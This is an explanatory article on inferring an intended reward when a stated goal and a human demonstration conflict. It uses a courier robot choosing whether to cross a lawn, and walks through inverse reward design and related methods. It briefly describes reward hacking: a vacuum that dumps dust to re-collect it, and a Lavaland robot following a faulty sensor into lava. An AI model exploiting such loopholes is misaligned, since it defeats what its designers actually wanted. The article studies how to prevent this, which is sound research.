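# Demonstrations that contradict a stated goal as evidence that the goal is misspecified

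## Stated goals, demonstrations and the reward behind both

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a machine estimates what a person wants from what that person says and does. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score, which an engineer has to supply. Defining the score is easy for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) but hard for tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices, gives this difficulty as the reason for learning the score from people instead.

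People can state a goal for a machine, and they can also demonstrate the task. Usually the two agree, but sometimes the demonstration scores badly on the stated goal. The person may have made a mistake in the demonstration, or the stated goal may not be what they wanted.

The *stated goal* is what the person explicitly gives the machine to pursue, whether a sentence, a success condition or a numerical reward. A stated goal in the form of a reward function is a *stated reward*, which many papers call a "proxy reward". A *demonstration* is behaviour by a person from which the machine should learn what that person wants. Both are evidence about the *intended reward*, the function that would score every outcome the way the person wants. Many papers call it the "true reward". Nobody observes it directly, and the person usually cannot write it out.

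A goal is *misspecified* when a machine pursuing it behaves worse, as measured by the intended reward, than it could have. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) repeats the stock example of a vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dust and so can eject the dust it holds and collect it again. By this definition, an incomplete goal is not misspecified if what the person left out never changes the best course of action.

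### The courier

Suppose a dispatcher tells a courier robot to minimise delivery time. Route A crosses a lawn and takes 4 minutes, while route B goes around the lawn and takes 6. A worker then demonstrates the delivery and takes route B, which is two minutes worse than route A by the stated goal. The example assumes that the dispatcher and the worker want the same thing from the robot.

The usual mathematical model for such a case is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states (where the courier is), a set of actions (where it can move next), the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the courier got there. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and a *trajectory* is one complete run of states and actions, here a single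 delivery.

Scoring every possible trajectory separately would be hopeless, so researchers usually describe trajectories by a few measurable properties, called *features*, and let the reward be a weighted sum of them:

reward = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

The weights determine the trade-offs between features. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of driving, where most people could list what matters but few could say exactly how much speed is worth how much safety. The courier example needs only two features, the number of minutes and whether the route crosses the lawn (1 if it does, 0 if not). Two hypotheses about the intended reward differ only in the weight on the lawn. Under hypothesis T, only time matters, so the reward is minus the number of minutes. Under hypothesis L, crossing the lawn also subtracts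 5 from the reward, as much as five minutes of delay.

| | Minutes | Crosses lawn | Reward on T | Reward on L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 4 | 1 | −4 | −9 |
| Route B | 6 | 0 | −6 | −6 |

Taken literally, the dispatcher's instruction is T, which favours route A, while L favours route B. Both hypotheses start at probability 0.5. A real system would have to consider every possible lawn cost and many other features, but two hypotheses are enough to show the reasoning.

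### From behaviour to reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for the reward that would explain an agent's behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998 as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave early algorithms for solving it.

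A machine could also copy the behaviour directly, but the argument for inferring a reward is that it applies better to new situations. A robot that has learned how strongly to avoid crossing a lawn can plan a new route wherever there is grass, which it could not do if it had only memorised "take route B". The largest published application of the method that Rawat and Rust know of is in route choice. It used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. An earlier model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the paths in a set of trips held back for testing.

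Many rewards fit the same behaviour. If the worker always takes the best route, the walk round the lawn shows only that the penalty for crossing is more than 2, the time lost by the detour. A penalty of 3 or 50 would fit equally well. So would a reward that gives every trajectory the same score, because then no route is better than any other. Rawat and Rust describe a less obvious case, in which the reward is the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities. This reward reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly but can give wrong predictions once the environment changes, and a reward was supposed to be more useful than copying the behaviour in exactly that situation.

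Early algorithms dealt with this ambiguity by adding a rule for picking one reward out of the many that fit a demonstration. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) instead gives each reward a probability and updates those probabilities using the expert's actions as evidence. Because a demonstration alone fits so many rewards, the stated goal is useful for choosing among them, even when it cannot be right as stated.

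### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule fixes how far evidence should shift the probabilities. For two competing hypotheses the handiest version uses odds, meaning the probability of one divided by the probability of the other. With D for the demonstration:

P(L | D) / P(T | D) = [P(D | L) / P(D | T)] × [P(L) / P(T)]

The last factor on the right is the *prior odds*, the ratio of the hypotheses' probabilities before the evidence. The factor in square brackets is the *likelihood ratio*, how many times more probable the evidence is if L is true than if T is. Their product is the *posterior odds*. The probabilities of the possible rewards after taking the evidence into account are together called the *posterior*.

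The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example with real numbers. Of roughly 275 million Americans alive at the start of 2000, about 2.4 million died during the year, so the odds that a randomly chosen one died were about 0.009. About 57 percent of those who died were at least 75, compared with 5.6 percent of those who lived, a likelihood ratio of about 10. Learning that the person was at least 75 therefore raises the odds tenfold to 0.09, a probability of about 8 percent. Death is still improbable despite this strong evidence because its initial probability was so low.

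A demonstration that is very improbable under T doesn't count against T if it is just as improbable under L, because only the ratio of the two probabilities changes the odds. The rule also doesn't determine the prior odds. The University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* states that the formula removes subjectivity from how a probability assignment should change with new information, but not from the assignment itself. For the courier, the prior odds are 1, so the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio. To calculate that ratio, we still need the probability that the worker would take route B under each hypothesis.

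### The Boltzmann choice rule

Those probabilities have to come from an *observation model*, an assumption about how probable each statement or demonstration would be under each possible intended reward. The simplest model, in which people always choose the best option, is too strict because it doesn't allow for mistakes. Route A is best under T, so the probability of seeing B under T would be zero, and a single absent-minded detour would permanently rule out T.

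The common remedy is the *Boltzmann rule*, under which better options are more probable but worse ones remain possible:

P(option) = exp(β × reward of option) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all options

The sum is over the *choice set*, the options from which we assume the person chose. When the *rationality coefficient* β is 0, every option is equally probable, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1.

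Suppose a person who cares only about time is choosing between two streets without lawns, one that takes 5 minutes and one that takes 6, so the rewards are −5 and −6. With β = 1, the probability of choosing the quicker street is e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁶), or about 0.73. With β = 5, it is 0.993. The odds between two options depend only on β and the difference in their rewards, so streets that take 55 and 56 minutes would give the same probabilities.

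That last property nearly forces the exponential form. Suppose the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their rewards, and better options are always more probable. With three options, the odds of the first over the second times the odds of the second over the third must equal the odds of the first over the third. So adding reward differences must multiply odds, and only exponential functions do that. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) uses this argument, which goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce (1959), as one step in a longer derivation. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the same formula by starting with a person who settles for an option that is on average within some margin of the best, where a wider margin means a lower β.

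Economists derived the formula from a different assumption. In their models, a person always chooses the best option but cares about things the observer cannot see. If those hidden considerations follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, the choices look Boltzmann to the observer. Ramachandran and Amir use the exponential for an expert who sometimes fails to pick the best action. The two accounts use the same arithmetic for a single choice but explain the choice differently. On Ramachandran and Amir's account, the worker who walks round the lawn may have blundered, while on the economists' account the worker had a reason that is missing from the robot's list of features.

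The value of β can mislead because it can be interpreted only once the units of reward are fixed. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In the courier example, β is 1 and reward is in minutes, so a route that takes one minute longer than another is about 2.7 times less probable. If reward were in seconds and β were still 1, the longer route would be about 10²⁶ times less probable, which would amount to assuming that the courier is almost perfectly rational.

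Near-duplicate options also distort the result. Pitis describes a language model choosing among eleven equally good replies, ten of them paraphrases of each other. The rule gives the ten paraphrases together about 91 percent of the probability and the one distinct reply about 9 percent. In the same way, if the robot counted ten slightly different diagonals across the grass as ten routes, it would expect the worker to cross the lawn more often, even though neither the lawn nor the worker had changed. The courier's choice set contains only A and B.

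Despite this, the rule has remained the default. *Human irrationality* (2021) called it the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard model of human decisions in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a system learns a reward from people's comparisons of its outputs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), however, argues that inferring human values accurately requires richer models of how people fall short of rationality.

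### Three responses to a contradiction

The robot has an instruction that favours route A and a demonstration of route B. It can discard the demonstration, correct the goal, or stay uncertain between T and L.

A robot that discards the demonstration treats "minimise time" as settled and crosses the lawn. In Bayesian terms, it could do this in two ways. It could give L a prior probability of zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise. Or it could set β to zero for the worker, which makes both routes equally probable whatever the worker wants, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Both assumptions are more extreme than they sound, because even a hundred walks round the lawn would not change the probability of L.

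Jeon and colleagues, who generally want machines to keep revising their rewards, concede that the designers of a safety-critical system such as an autonomous car may need to set some constraints that learning cannot change. They add that a machine with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand. A courier company might reasonably keep its delivery policy unchanged after one employee takes a stray detour.

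Correcting the goal means concluding that the dispatcher left something out. The robot replaces T with L, goes round this lawn, and goes round others where the detour is worth it. To do this, it must treat the instruction as possibly wrong about the intended goal, just as inverse reward design treats a stated reward as evidence about the intended reward rather than its definition. It must also weigh the instruction against the walk, and reward-rational implicit choice provides a way to do so by modelling both as choices that a person made from a set of options. The danger is that if the worker was merely daydreaming, the robot now loses two minutes at every such lawn, and the dispatcher, who asked for speed, may not find out why.

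A robot that stays uncertain keeps both hypotheses, each with its posterior probability, and lets both affect what it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that such a robot can plan cautiously where the right answer is unclear, or ask for help. If it has to act without asking, it can minimize its expected loss by following the policy that is optimal for the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities, as Ramachandran and Amir proved. Caution may take minutes that the dispatcher would rather have saved, and a question requires somebody's attention.

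Staying uncertain about the goal and correcting it differ only in degree. With finite rewards and a finite β, the Boltzmann rule never gives a route zero probability, so no number of demonstrations takes T to zero. Once the odds are lopsided enough, the robot behaves as if it had replaced the goal. How lopsided they must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong about the lawn.

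## The stated goal as evidence of what its author wanted

To use the dispatcher's instruction as evidence, the courier robot has to estimate how likely the dispatcher would be to say "minimise delivery time" if only time mattered, and how likely if lawns mattered too. Inverse reward design derives both probabilities by treating the reward as something a person chose with particular situations in mind.

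### Reward design and its inverse

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin with the problem facing whoever writes the reward, which Singh and colleagues had formalised in 2010. It has four ingredients:

- the intended reward, which the designer knows only implicitly
- the *design environment*, a Markov decision process without its reward, in which the designer expects the robot to work
- the set of rewards that the designer could state
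- a model of the robot, which gives the probability of each trajectory when the robot pursues a particular stated reward in the design environment

The designer looks for a stated reward that makes the robot's behavior in the design environment score well on the intended reward. Inverse reward design reverses this process. The robot uses the stated reward, the design environment and a model of how robots respond to rewards to infer a probability for each possible intended reward.

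In the paper's running example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps of dirt and grass, and it works. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward doesn't penalise. A huge penalty for lava wouldn't have changed the robot's behaviour in any of her tests, so she had no reason to include one. If the robot accounts for what the test maps contained, it shouldn't treat the missing penalty as evidence that lava is harmless.

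The assumption behind this is that a stated reward is probable to the extent that it leads to good behaviour in the design environment. As a formula:

P(stated reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × average intended reward of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the design environment)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The stated reward determines what the robot does, and the intended reward determines how good that behavior is. The formula is the Boltzmann rule again, with rewards as the options, and β now measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.

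Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to how people interpret language. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The method and the listener both interpret a statement by considering what else its author could have said and what difference it would have made.

### The courier's instruction

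Suppose the dispatcher could have given either of two instructions, "minimise time" (T) or "minimise time, but count crossing a lawn as five extra minutes" (L). The result of each would have depended on where the dispatcher tried it.

If the dispatcher tested the robot only on streets without lawns, both instructions would have sent it down the same street. The dispatcher therefore had nothing to gain from the longer instruction, whatever the intended reward. Each instruction then has a probability of 0.5 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and "minimise time" is no evidence about lawns.

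If the dispatcher tested on this site, the two instructions lead to different routes:

| Instruction | Robot's route | Reward if T is intended | Reward if L is intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise time | A | −4 | −9 |
| Minimise time, lawn counts as 5 minutes | B | −6 | −6 |

With β = 1, the probability of "minimise time" is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.881 if T is intended and e⁻⁹ / (e⁻⁹ + e⁻⁶) = 0.047 if L is, so the odds favour T by 18.6 to 1. A dispatcher who cared about the lawn would have watched the robot drive across it and probably changed the instruction.

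This calculation assumes that the robot always takes the best route by the stated reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a noisier robot that itself follows the Boltzmann rule, so "minimise time" leads it to take route A only 88 percent of the time. The instruction then has less effect on which route the robot takes, and the odds fall to about 11 to 1.

### The normalising constant

To turn the proportionality into a probability, we divide by a *normalising constant*, the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have stated. That sum has two terms for the dispatcher, but a designer who can set fifty weights to any value has infinitely many options, and evaluating each one requires solving a planning problem to find out what the robot would do.

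Skipping the division gives wrong answers because the constant differs for each candidate intended reward. In the courier example, it would give odds of e⁻⁴ to e⁻⁹, or 148 to 1, instead of 18.6 to 1. A version of L that added 100 to the score of every route would be favored over every other candidate by a factor of more than 10⁴⁰, although it recommends the same routes as L.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. One draws a finite sample of rewards that the designer might have stated, plans with each, and sums over the sample. They found that it helped to include the candidate intended reward itself in the sum. The other replaces the sum over stated rewards with a sum over the trajectories that are possible in the design environment, and raises the result to the power β. This gives

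P(intended reward | stated reward) ∝ [exp(intended reward of the robot's average behaviour) / sum over trajectories of exp(intended reward)]^β × prior

The fraction in square brackets is the probability of a single demonstration under the Boltzmann rule with a rationality coefficient of 1. Raising it to the power β is equivalent to seeing that demonstration β times. So the robot can process a stated reward by working out how it would behave in the design environment if it pursued that reward, pretending that an expert demonstrated this behaviour β times, and running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. It uses a larger β when it trusts the designer more.

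For the courier with β = 1, the instruction "minimise time", tested on this site, counts as one imaginary delivery along route A, and the odds are again 18.6 to 1. With β = 2, the approximation using imaginary deliveries gives odds of 345 to 1, close to the 397 to 1 given by the exact formula.

This lets a robot treat goals and demonstrations as the same kind of evidence, so it can count a real walk round the lawn alongside the imaginary drives across it. But the imaginary demonstrations all take place in the design environment. If that environment had no lawn, even a thousand of them give no information about lawns, and trusting the dispatcher more doesn't help.

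### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world called Lavaland, where a robot moves between cells of dirt, grass, lava and target. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 5 percent lava, with the rest dirt and grass in almost the same proportion as before. The researchers compared the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava when it took the stated reward literally and when it used each of the two approximations.

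The task had four versions. In the simplest, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava, but the weight on lava made no difference in training. Another version imitated *reward hacking*, in which a machine collects reward through a loophole. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test, one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. A robot that relied on the second sensor would head for the lava.

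In the other two versions, each terrain produced a noisy list of 50 numbers instead of a label, and there was no lava detector. In one version, the researchers fitted a reward directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of target (worth 1), dirt (0.1) and grass (−0.2). In the other, a classifier sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on its output.

The robots using inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal robot, both where the designer had forgotten lava and where the sensor readings conflicted. They also avoided lava when they had no feature for it, because rewards that implicitly penalised lava fitted the training maps as well as the stated reward. The version with the classifier was much harder for every method. The classifier had not been trained on lava, so on most maps it was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a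 target.

These experiments are small, and nobody outside the research team wrote any of the rewards. The researchers drew the stated reward at random in the two simpler versions and fixed it themselves in the others. One conference reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked for a realistic task with a reward from a human, and another asked what to do about the prior, which the submitted version didn't discuss. The literal robot also just maximised its reward, while the others combined the new inference with a cautious planner, so some of the improvement may come from the caution.

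### Planning for the worst case

A robot that maximises its expected reward plans with the average of the candidate rewards, so it ignores how much they differ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of rewards from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose lowest score across the sample is highest.

The researchers tried this in two ways. The robot can find the single worst reward for a whole trajectory, or it can find the worst reward separately at each step, which is more cautious because a different reward can apply to each cell. The per-step version worked substantially better. The researchers suggest that this is because, for each kind of terrain, the sample then needs only some reward that penalises it, whereas the whole-trajectory version needs a single reward that penalises every kind.

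A problem with worst-case planning is that the robot's choice can depend on where the zero of the reward scale is set. In the courier example, measured against route B, route A scores +2 under T and −3 under L, so its worst case is −3 and the robot takes B. Measured against route A, route B scores −2 under T and +3 under L, so its worst case is −2 and the robot takes A, even though the candidate rewards haven't changed. A robot that maximises expected reward doesn't have this problem, because moving the zero changes every route's average by the same amount. In the Lavaland comparison, setting the zero at the average behaviour from training worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps. The researchers expect the right zero to depend on the situation.

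How probable each reward is also has little effect on the method's choice. When the dispatcher has tested the instruction on this site, L is about 5 percent probable. A robot that maximised its expected reward would cross the lawn, since it would go round only if L were at least 40 percent probable. But if a robot using the method samples 100 rewards, there is a 99.5 percent chance that L is among them, and with the scores in the table it will then go round. A bigger sample makes the robot more cautious without any new evidence about what the dispatcher wants.

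Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. Alice's robot would keep away from a giant pot of gold if the training maps had no gold in them. The Lavaland experiments couldn't show this drawback because lava was the only new terrain. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to overcoming it.

### Getting more out of the designer

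*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) works out what such questions might look like. In its example, Alice is designing the reward for a program that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the best ticket in her test set, a $7 nonstop flight. Because the program never wrongly picked an overnight flight during testing, she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise them, and it later buys a cheap overnight ticket.

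Inverse reward design would make the program uncertain about overnight flights, but it couldn't determine what Alice prefers, because her reward shows only which ticket she thinks is best. So the program offers her a choice between two rewards that both ignore layovers, one that would buy a $6 overnight ticket and one that would buy an $8 daytime ticket. She wants neither ticket, but by choosing the reward that buys the daytime one, she shows that she would pay to avoid flying at night.

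Comparing bad options can provide far more information than naming the best one. If there are ten possible rewards and the designer never makes mistakes, naming the best has ten possible outcomes, while comparing pairs can eventually establish the full ranking, which has about 3.6 million. Mindermann and colleagues tested this on a navigation task and on ticket buying, with 100 flights described by 20 features. After as few as five small, randomly chosen questions, behaviour in new environments was better than with ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing the questions expected to be most informative helped substantially more. The designers were simulated and answered using the same formula the program used to interpret their answers, so the results don't show how well the method works with real people.

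Questions also cannot reveal anything about a feature that is missing from the design environment. Suppose the dispatcher's test site had a lawn, but only on routes too slow to matter. Questions about those routes would show whether lawns matter. If the site had no lawn, each possible answer would be as probable under T as under L.

To cover more situations, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment without worrying about whether it works in the others. They then multiply the likelihoods of these rewards to get a posterior for the one intended reward behind them all. Two of the rewards can have different numbers without contradicting each other, because each is evidence only about good behaviour in its own environment.

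In this study, people did write the rewards, using sliders to set the weights. Thirty participants did this for five grid worlds, and sixty for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4 percent less time on average than writing one reward for all of them. It also led to 69.8 percent less *regret*, the intended reward lost by not behaving optimally, in environments that the participants hadn't seen. In the grid worlds, even the single reward worked better when the program treated it as evidence rather than as the definition of the task. This gives some support for inverse reward design with rewards that people wrote.

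The participants didn't have to decide what they wanted, though, because Ratner and colleagues showed them the desired trajectory and asked them to find weights that would produce it. The method also assumes that each reward is independent of the others once the intended reward is fixed. A designer who carries the same misconception from one environment to the next breaks this assumption. If the dispatcher says "minimise time" after testing at two sites like this one, the program multiplies 18.6 by 18.6 and gets odds of 345 to 1 for T. But if the dispatcher repeated the first instruction without looking again, the odds should still be 18.6 to 1.

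In follow-up experiments by the same group, participants finished faster in environments where many different rewards would produce the desired trajectory, but the result transferred less well to new environments. So a stated goal is weaker evidence of what its author wants when it was easy to get right.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a very capable agent that maximises a fixed reward defined on outcomes. They prove a lower bound on how much information this reward must contain about the intended one if it has to be safe from the start. Roughly, the bound is the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer has to list so that at least one will turn out to be achievable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest describing one outcome might take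 terabytes and the list might have millions or billions of entries.

An agent can't overcome this bound by interpreting the message cleverly, because the reward it infers can't contain more information about the designer's wishes than the message did. But the proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An extended version assumes this only for outcomes in different groups. The courier's problem is much easier, since a single number determines how bad it is to cross any lawn. Marklund and colleagues suggest that agents keep updating the reward as they work, by asking questions and learning from the designer's reactions and the environment.

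### What the author believed

All of these methods require knowing the design environment. In Lavaland, the researchers gave the robot the training map, but a courier robot would have to find out where the dispatcher tested it, perhaps from test records. Even complete records might not be enough, because the dispatcher could have been wrong about the site.

Suppose the dispatcher had this site in mind but believed that a fence closed off the lawn. The dispatcher would then expect both instructions to lead to route B, the only route they thought possible. "Minimise time" would be no evidence for T, even though the dispatcher had thought about this exact delivery. A robot that assumed the dispatcher knew about a gap in the fence would wrongly count the instruction as 18.6 to 1 in favour of crossing.

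*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) centres on such false beliefs. In its account, a person expects the robot to visit some states and avoid others, and specifies a reward because they believe that pursuing it would meet those expectations. The reward is misspecified if at least one optimal behaviour in the robot's real world violates them. *Inverse Reward Design* instead measures success by an intended reward that applies in both the design environment and the real one.

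Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that there may be no such reward. In their example, a robot has two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and its supervisor mistakes each switch for the other. Any reward the supervisor would approve makes the robot press the wrong switch. They conclude that this rules out methods like inverse reward design.

That conclusion is too strong. In their example, the robot can't act once it reaches either end state, and rewards attach to actions, so the supervisor can only reward pressing a switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would satisfy the supervisor and lead the robot to the correct switch. Inverse reward design can handle this mistake if the robot treats the world the supervisor imagined as the design environment. In that world, pressing the wrong switch leads to safety, so the robot can infer that the supervisor wants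 safety and press the other one. The example does show that the robot needs to know the person's beliefs as well as the tests they ran.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's own method assumes that the robot knows those beliefs. The robot first finds every state that no optimal behaviour would visit in the world as the person imagines it, and treats these states as possibly forbidden. It treats states that every optimal behaviour would visit as possible goals. It then looks for a plan in the real world that reaches all the possible goals and avoids everything possibly forbidden. If there isn't one, it asks about the states in the way. For the dispatcher who believes the fence is there, the lawn would be possibly forbidden, and the robot could go round it without asking. If the lawn were the only way to the door, the robot would have to ask whether it may cross.

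They tested this on five kinds of grid world, with up to 144 cells. The robot asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the task, and its plans are guaranteed to meet the expectations if its model of the person is correct. A heavily simplified version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. It computed no posterior, rewarded every possible goal, penalised every possibly forbidden state and couldn't ask questions. So the comparison mostly shows the value of asking, and is only weak evidence against inverse reward design in its original form.

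*Goal Alignment* (2023) applies the same idea to goals that are conditions on the final state. Such a goal is misaligned if some sequence of actions would satisfy it in the robot's world without achieving everything the person wanted. For example, "the parcel is at the door" is misaligned if the dispatcher also wanted the grass intact. The missing conditions have to come from the plan the person expected the robot to follow, which is close to using a demonstration to correct the goal.

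A robot that doesn't know the design environment can treat it as one more uncertain quantity. Suppose the courier knows only the probability that the dispatcher tested the instruction on this site, with correct beliefs about it, and that otherwise there was no lawn in the tests. Suppose also that this probability is the same whether T or L is intended. Averaging over the two cases gives the following odds:

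| Probability that the dispatcher tested here | Odds for T from the instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 to 1 |
| 1 | 18.6 to 1 |

A 10 percent doubt about where the dispatcher tested the robot halves the odds. If L is intended, "minimise time" is a rare mistake for a dispatcher who watched the robot cross the lawn, but an ordinary thing to say for one who saw no lawn during testing. Even a small chance that the dispatcher saw no lawn therefore accounts for much of the probability of that instruction. The robot can observe where the worker walked, so the walk raises no such doubt.

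## The demonstration as evidence, and how the two are combined

The courier robot can't directly compare the worker's walk with the dispatcher's instruction, because one is a path and the other is a sentence. Reward-rational implicit choice, the framework of Jeon and colleagues, makes them comparable by treating each as a person's choice from a set of options.

### Choice sets and groundings

A reward scores trajectories. It doesn't score sentences, or the act of pressing an off switch. To interpret a piece of behaviour, the robot therefore needs to know both the choice set and the *grounding*, the rule that turns each option into the robot behaviour it stands for. The Boltzmann rule then works the same way for every kind of evidence:

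P(choice | reward) = exp(β × average reward of the behaviour the choice stands for) / sum of the same exponential over the choice set

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, as before.

A person who switches the robot off has a choice set of two options, switching it off and leaving it alone. Leaving it alone stands for the trajectory the robot was about to complete. Switching it off stands for the same trajectory up to that moment, followed by standing still. So the robot learns that the person prefers it standing still to what it was about to do, even if the person only wanted to prevent an accident, not to teach it anything.

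Demonstrations, sentences and stated rewards fit the scheme as follows:

| Evidence | Choice set | Grounding | In the courier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself | The worker could have walked A or B, and walked B |
| Sentence | Every instruction the person might have given | An even mix of all trajectories that fit the instruction | "Keep off the lawn" stands for route B |
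| Stated reward | Every reward the designer might have written | What the robot does in the design environment when it pursues that reward | "Minimise time" stands for route A if the dispatcher tested it here |

The robot grounds a sentence in its literal meaning, but also considers what else the speaker could have said. A listener does the same when they take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are. Jeon and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation as in the rational speech acts model, a standard account of how listeners work out what a speaker means.

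Suppose the dispatcher could say only "deliver the parcel", which fits both routes, or "keep off the lawn", which fits only B. The average rewards of these sentences are −5 and −6 under T, and −7.5 and −6 under L. With β = 1, the dispatcher would choose "deliver the parcel" with probability 0.73 under T and 0.18 under L. That sentence therefore favours T by 4 to 1, even though it mentions neither time nor grass, because a dispatcher who cared about the lawn would probably have chosen the other one.

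The robot's conclusion depends on whether it treats the dispatcher's instruction, "minimise delivery time", as a sentence about this site or as a stated reward tested where there was no lawn. As a sentence, the instruction fits only route A and favours T by 18.6 to 1, but as a stated reward it is no evidence about lawns.

The scheme extends to evidence that nobody meant to give. If a carpet lies between the robot and its destination and nobody has walked on it, people have probably avoided it on purpose. A lawn with no footprints on the shortest way to the door would likewise favour L before any demonstration. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) expresses six kinds of feedback, including numerical ratings, as choice sets and groundings. But people don't list the options they turned down, so the robot usually has to guess the choice set, and it may guess wrong.

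### Multiplying the evidence

If several observations are independent once the intended reward is fixed, the probability of seeing all of them is a product:

P(all observations | reward) = P(observation 1 | reward) × P(observation 2 | reward) × …

Each observation has its own choice set, grounding and β, so the robot can give different weight to the dispatcher's wording and the worker's steps. With two hypotheses, the robot multiplies the prior odds by each observation's likelihood ratio.

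The independence assumption means that the instruction and the walk are connected only through the intended reward. Both depend on what people want from the robot, so learning about one should change what the robot expects of the other. Once the reward is known, though, the instruction gives no further help in predicting the walk. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) explains that, for a series of demonstrations, the assumption means the person gives each new one without considering the earlier ones. The assumption fails if a second worker follows the first one's footprints. It also fails if the worker has heard the instruction, thinks it is wrong, and walks round the lawn to make that point.

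### The courier's posterior

The worker could have taken either route. With β = 1, the probability of route B is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.119 under T and e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁹ + e⁻⁶) = 0.953 under L, so the worker's choice of route B is about 8 times as likely under L as under T.

If the dispatcher wrote the goal for a site without a lawn, the instruction favours neither L nor T. The probability of L then depends on the walk and is 0.89, so the robot goes round. If the dispatcher tested the goal on this site, the instruction favours T by 18.6 to 1. This outweighs the evidence from the walk and leaves the probability of L at 0.30, below the 0.4 needed for going round, so the robot still crosses the lawn. A second independent demonstration raises the probability to 0.77, and the robot goes round.

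The instruction outweighs a single walk, even with the same β, because it would be the bigger mistake. A dispatcher who wanted L but said "minimise time" would lose 3 points of reward, while a worker who wanted T but walked round would lose only 2. The Boltzmann rule makes bigger mistakes rarer, so a mistaken instruction is less likely than a mistaken walk.

The robot may not know where the dispatcher tested the goal. The table combines the walks with the instruction for different degrees of confidence that it was here, with correct beliefs about the site:

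| Probability that the dispatcher tested here | L after the instruction | L after one walk | L after two walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

After one walk, the robot crosses the lawn only if it is about 95 percent sure that the dispatcher tested the goal here. With these numbers, a stated goal can override even a single demonstration only when its author almost certainly had this situation in mind.

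The answer also depends on how careful the robot assumes the worker is. If β for the worker is 0.5, the walk favours L by only 3 to 1, and if it is 2, by 55 to 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that β also determines which kind of evidence is most useful. Demonstrations were the most informative for highly rational people, while comparisons between options were more informative for less rational ones. A demonstrator has a very large set of options, and a careless one can end up with an option that shows little about what they want.

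### A robot arm taught in three steps

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the combination with a simulated robot arm that must reach a goal while trading off efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They consider 1,371 possible combinations of weights on these three factors.

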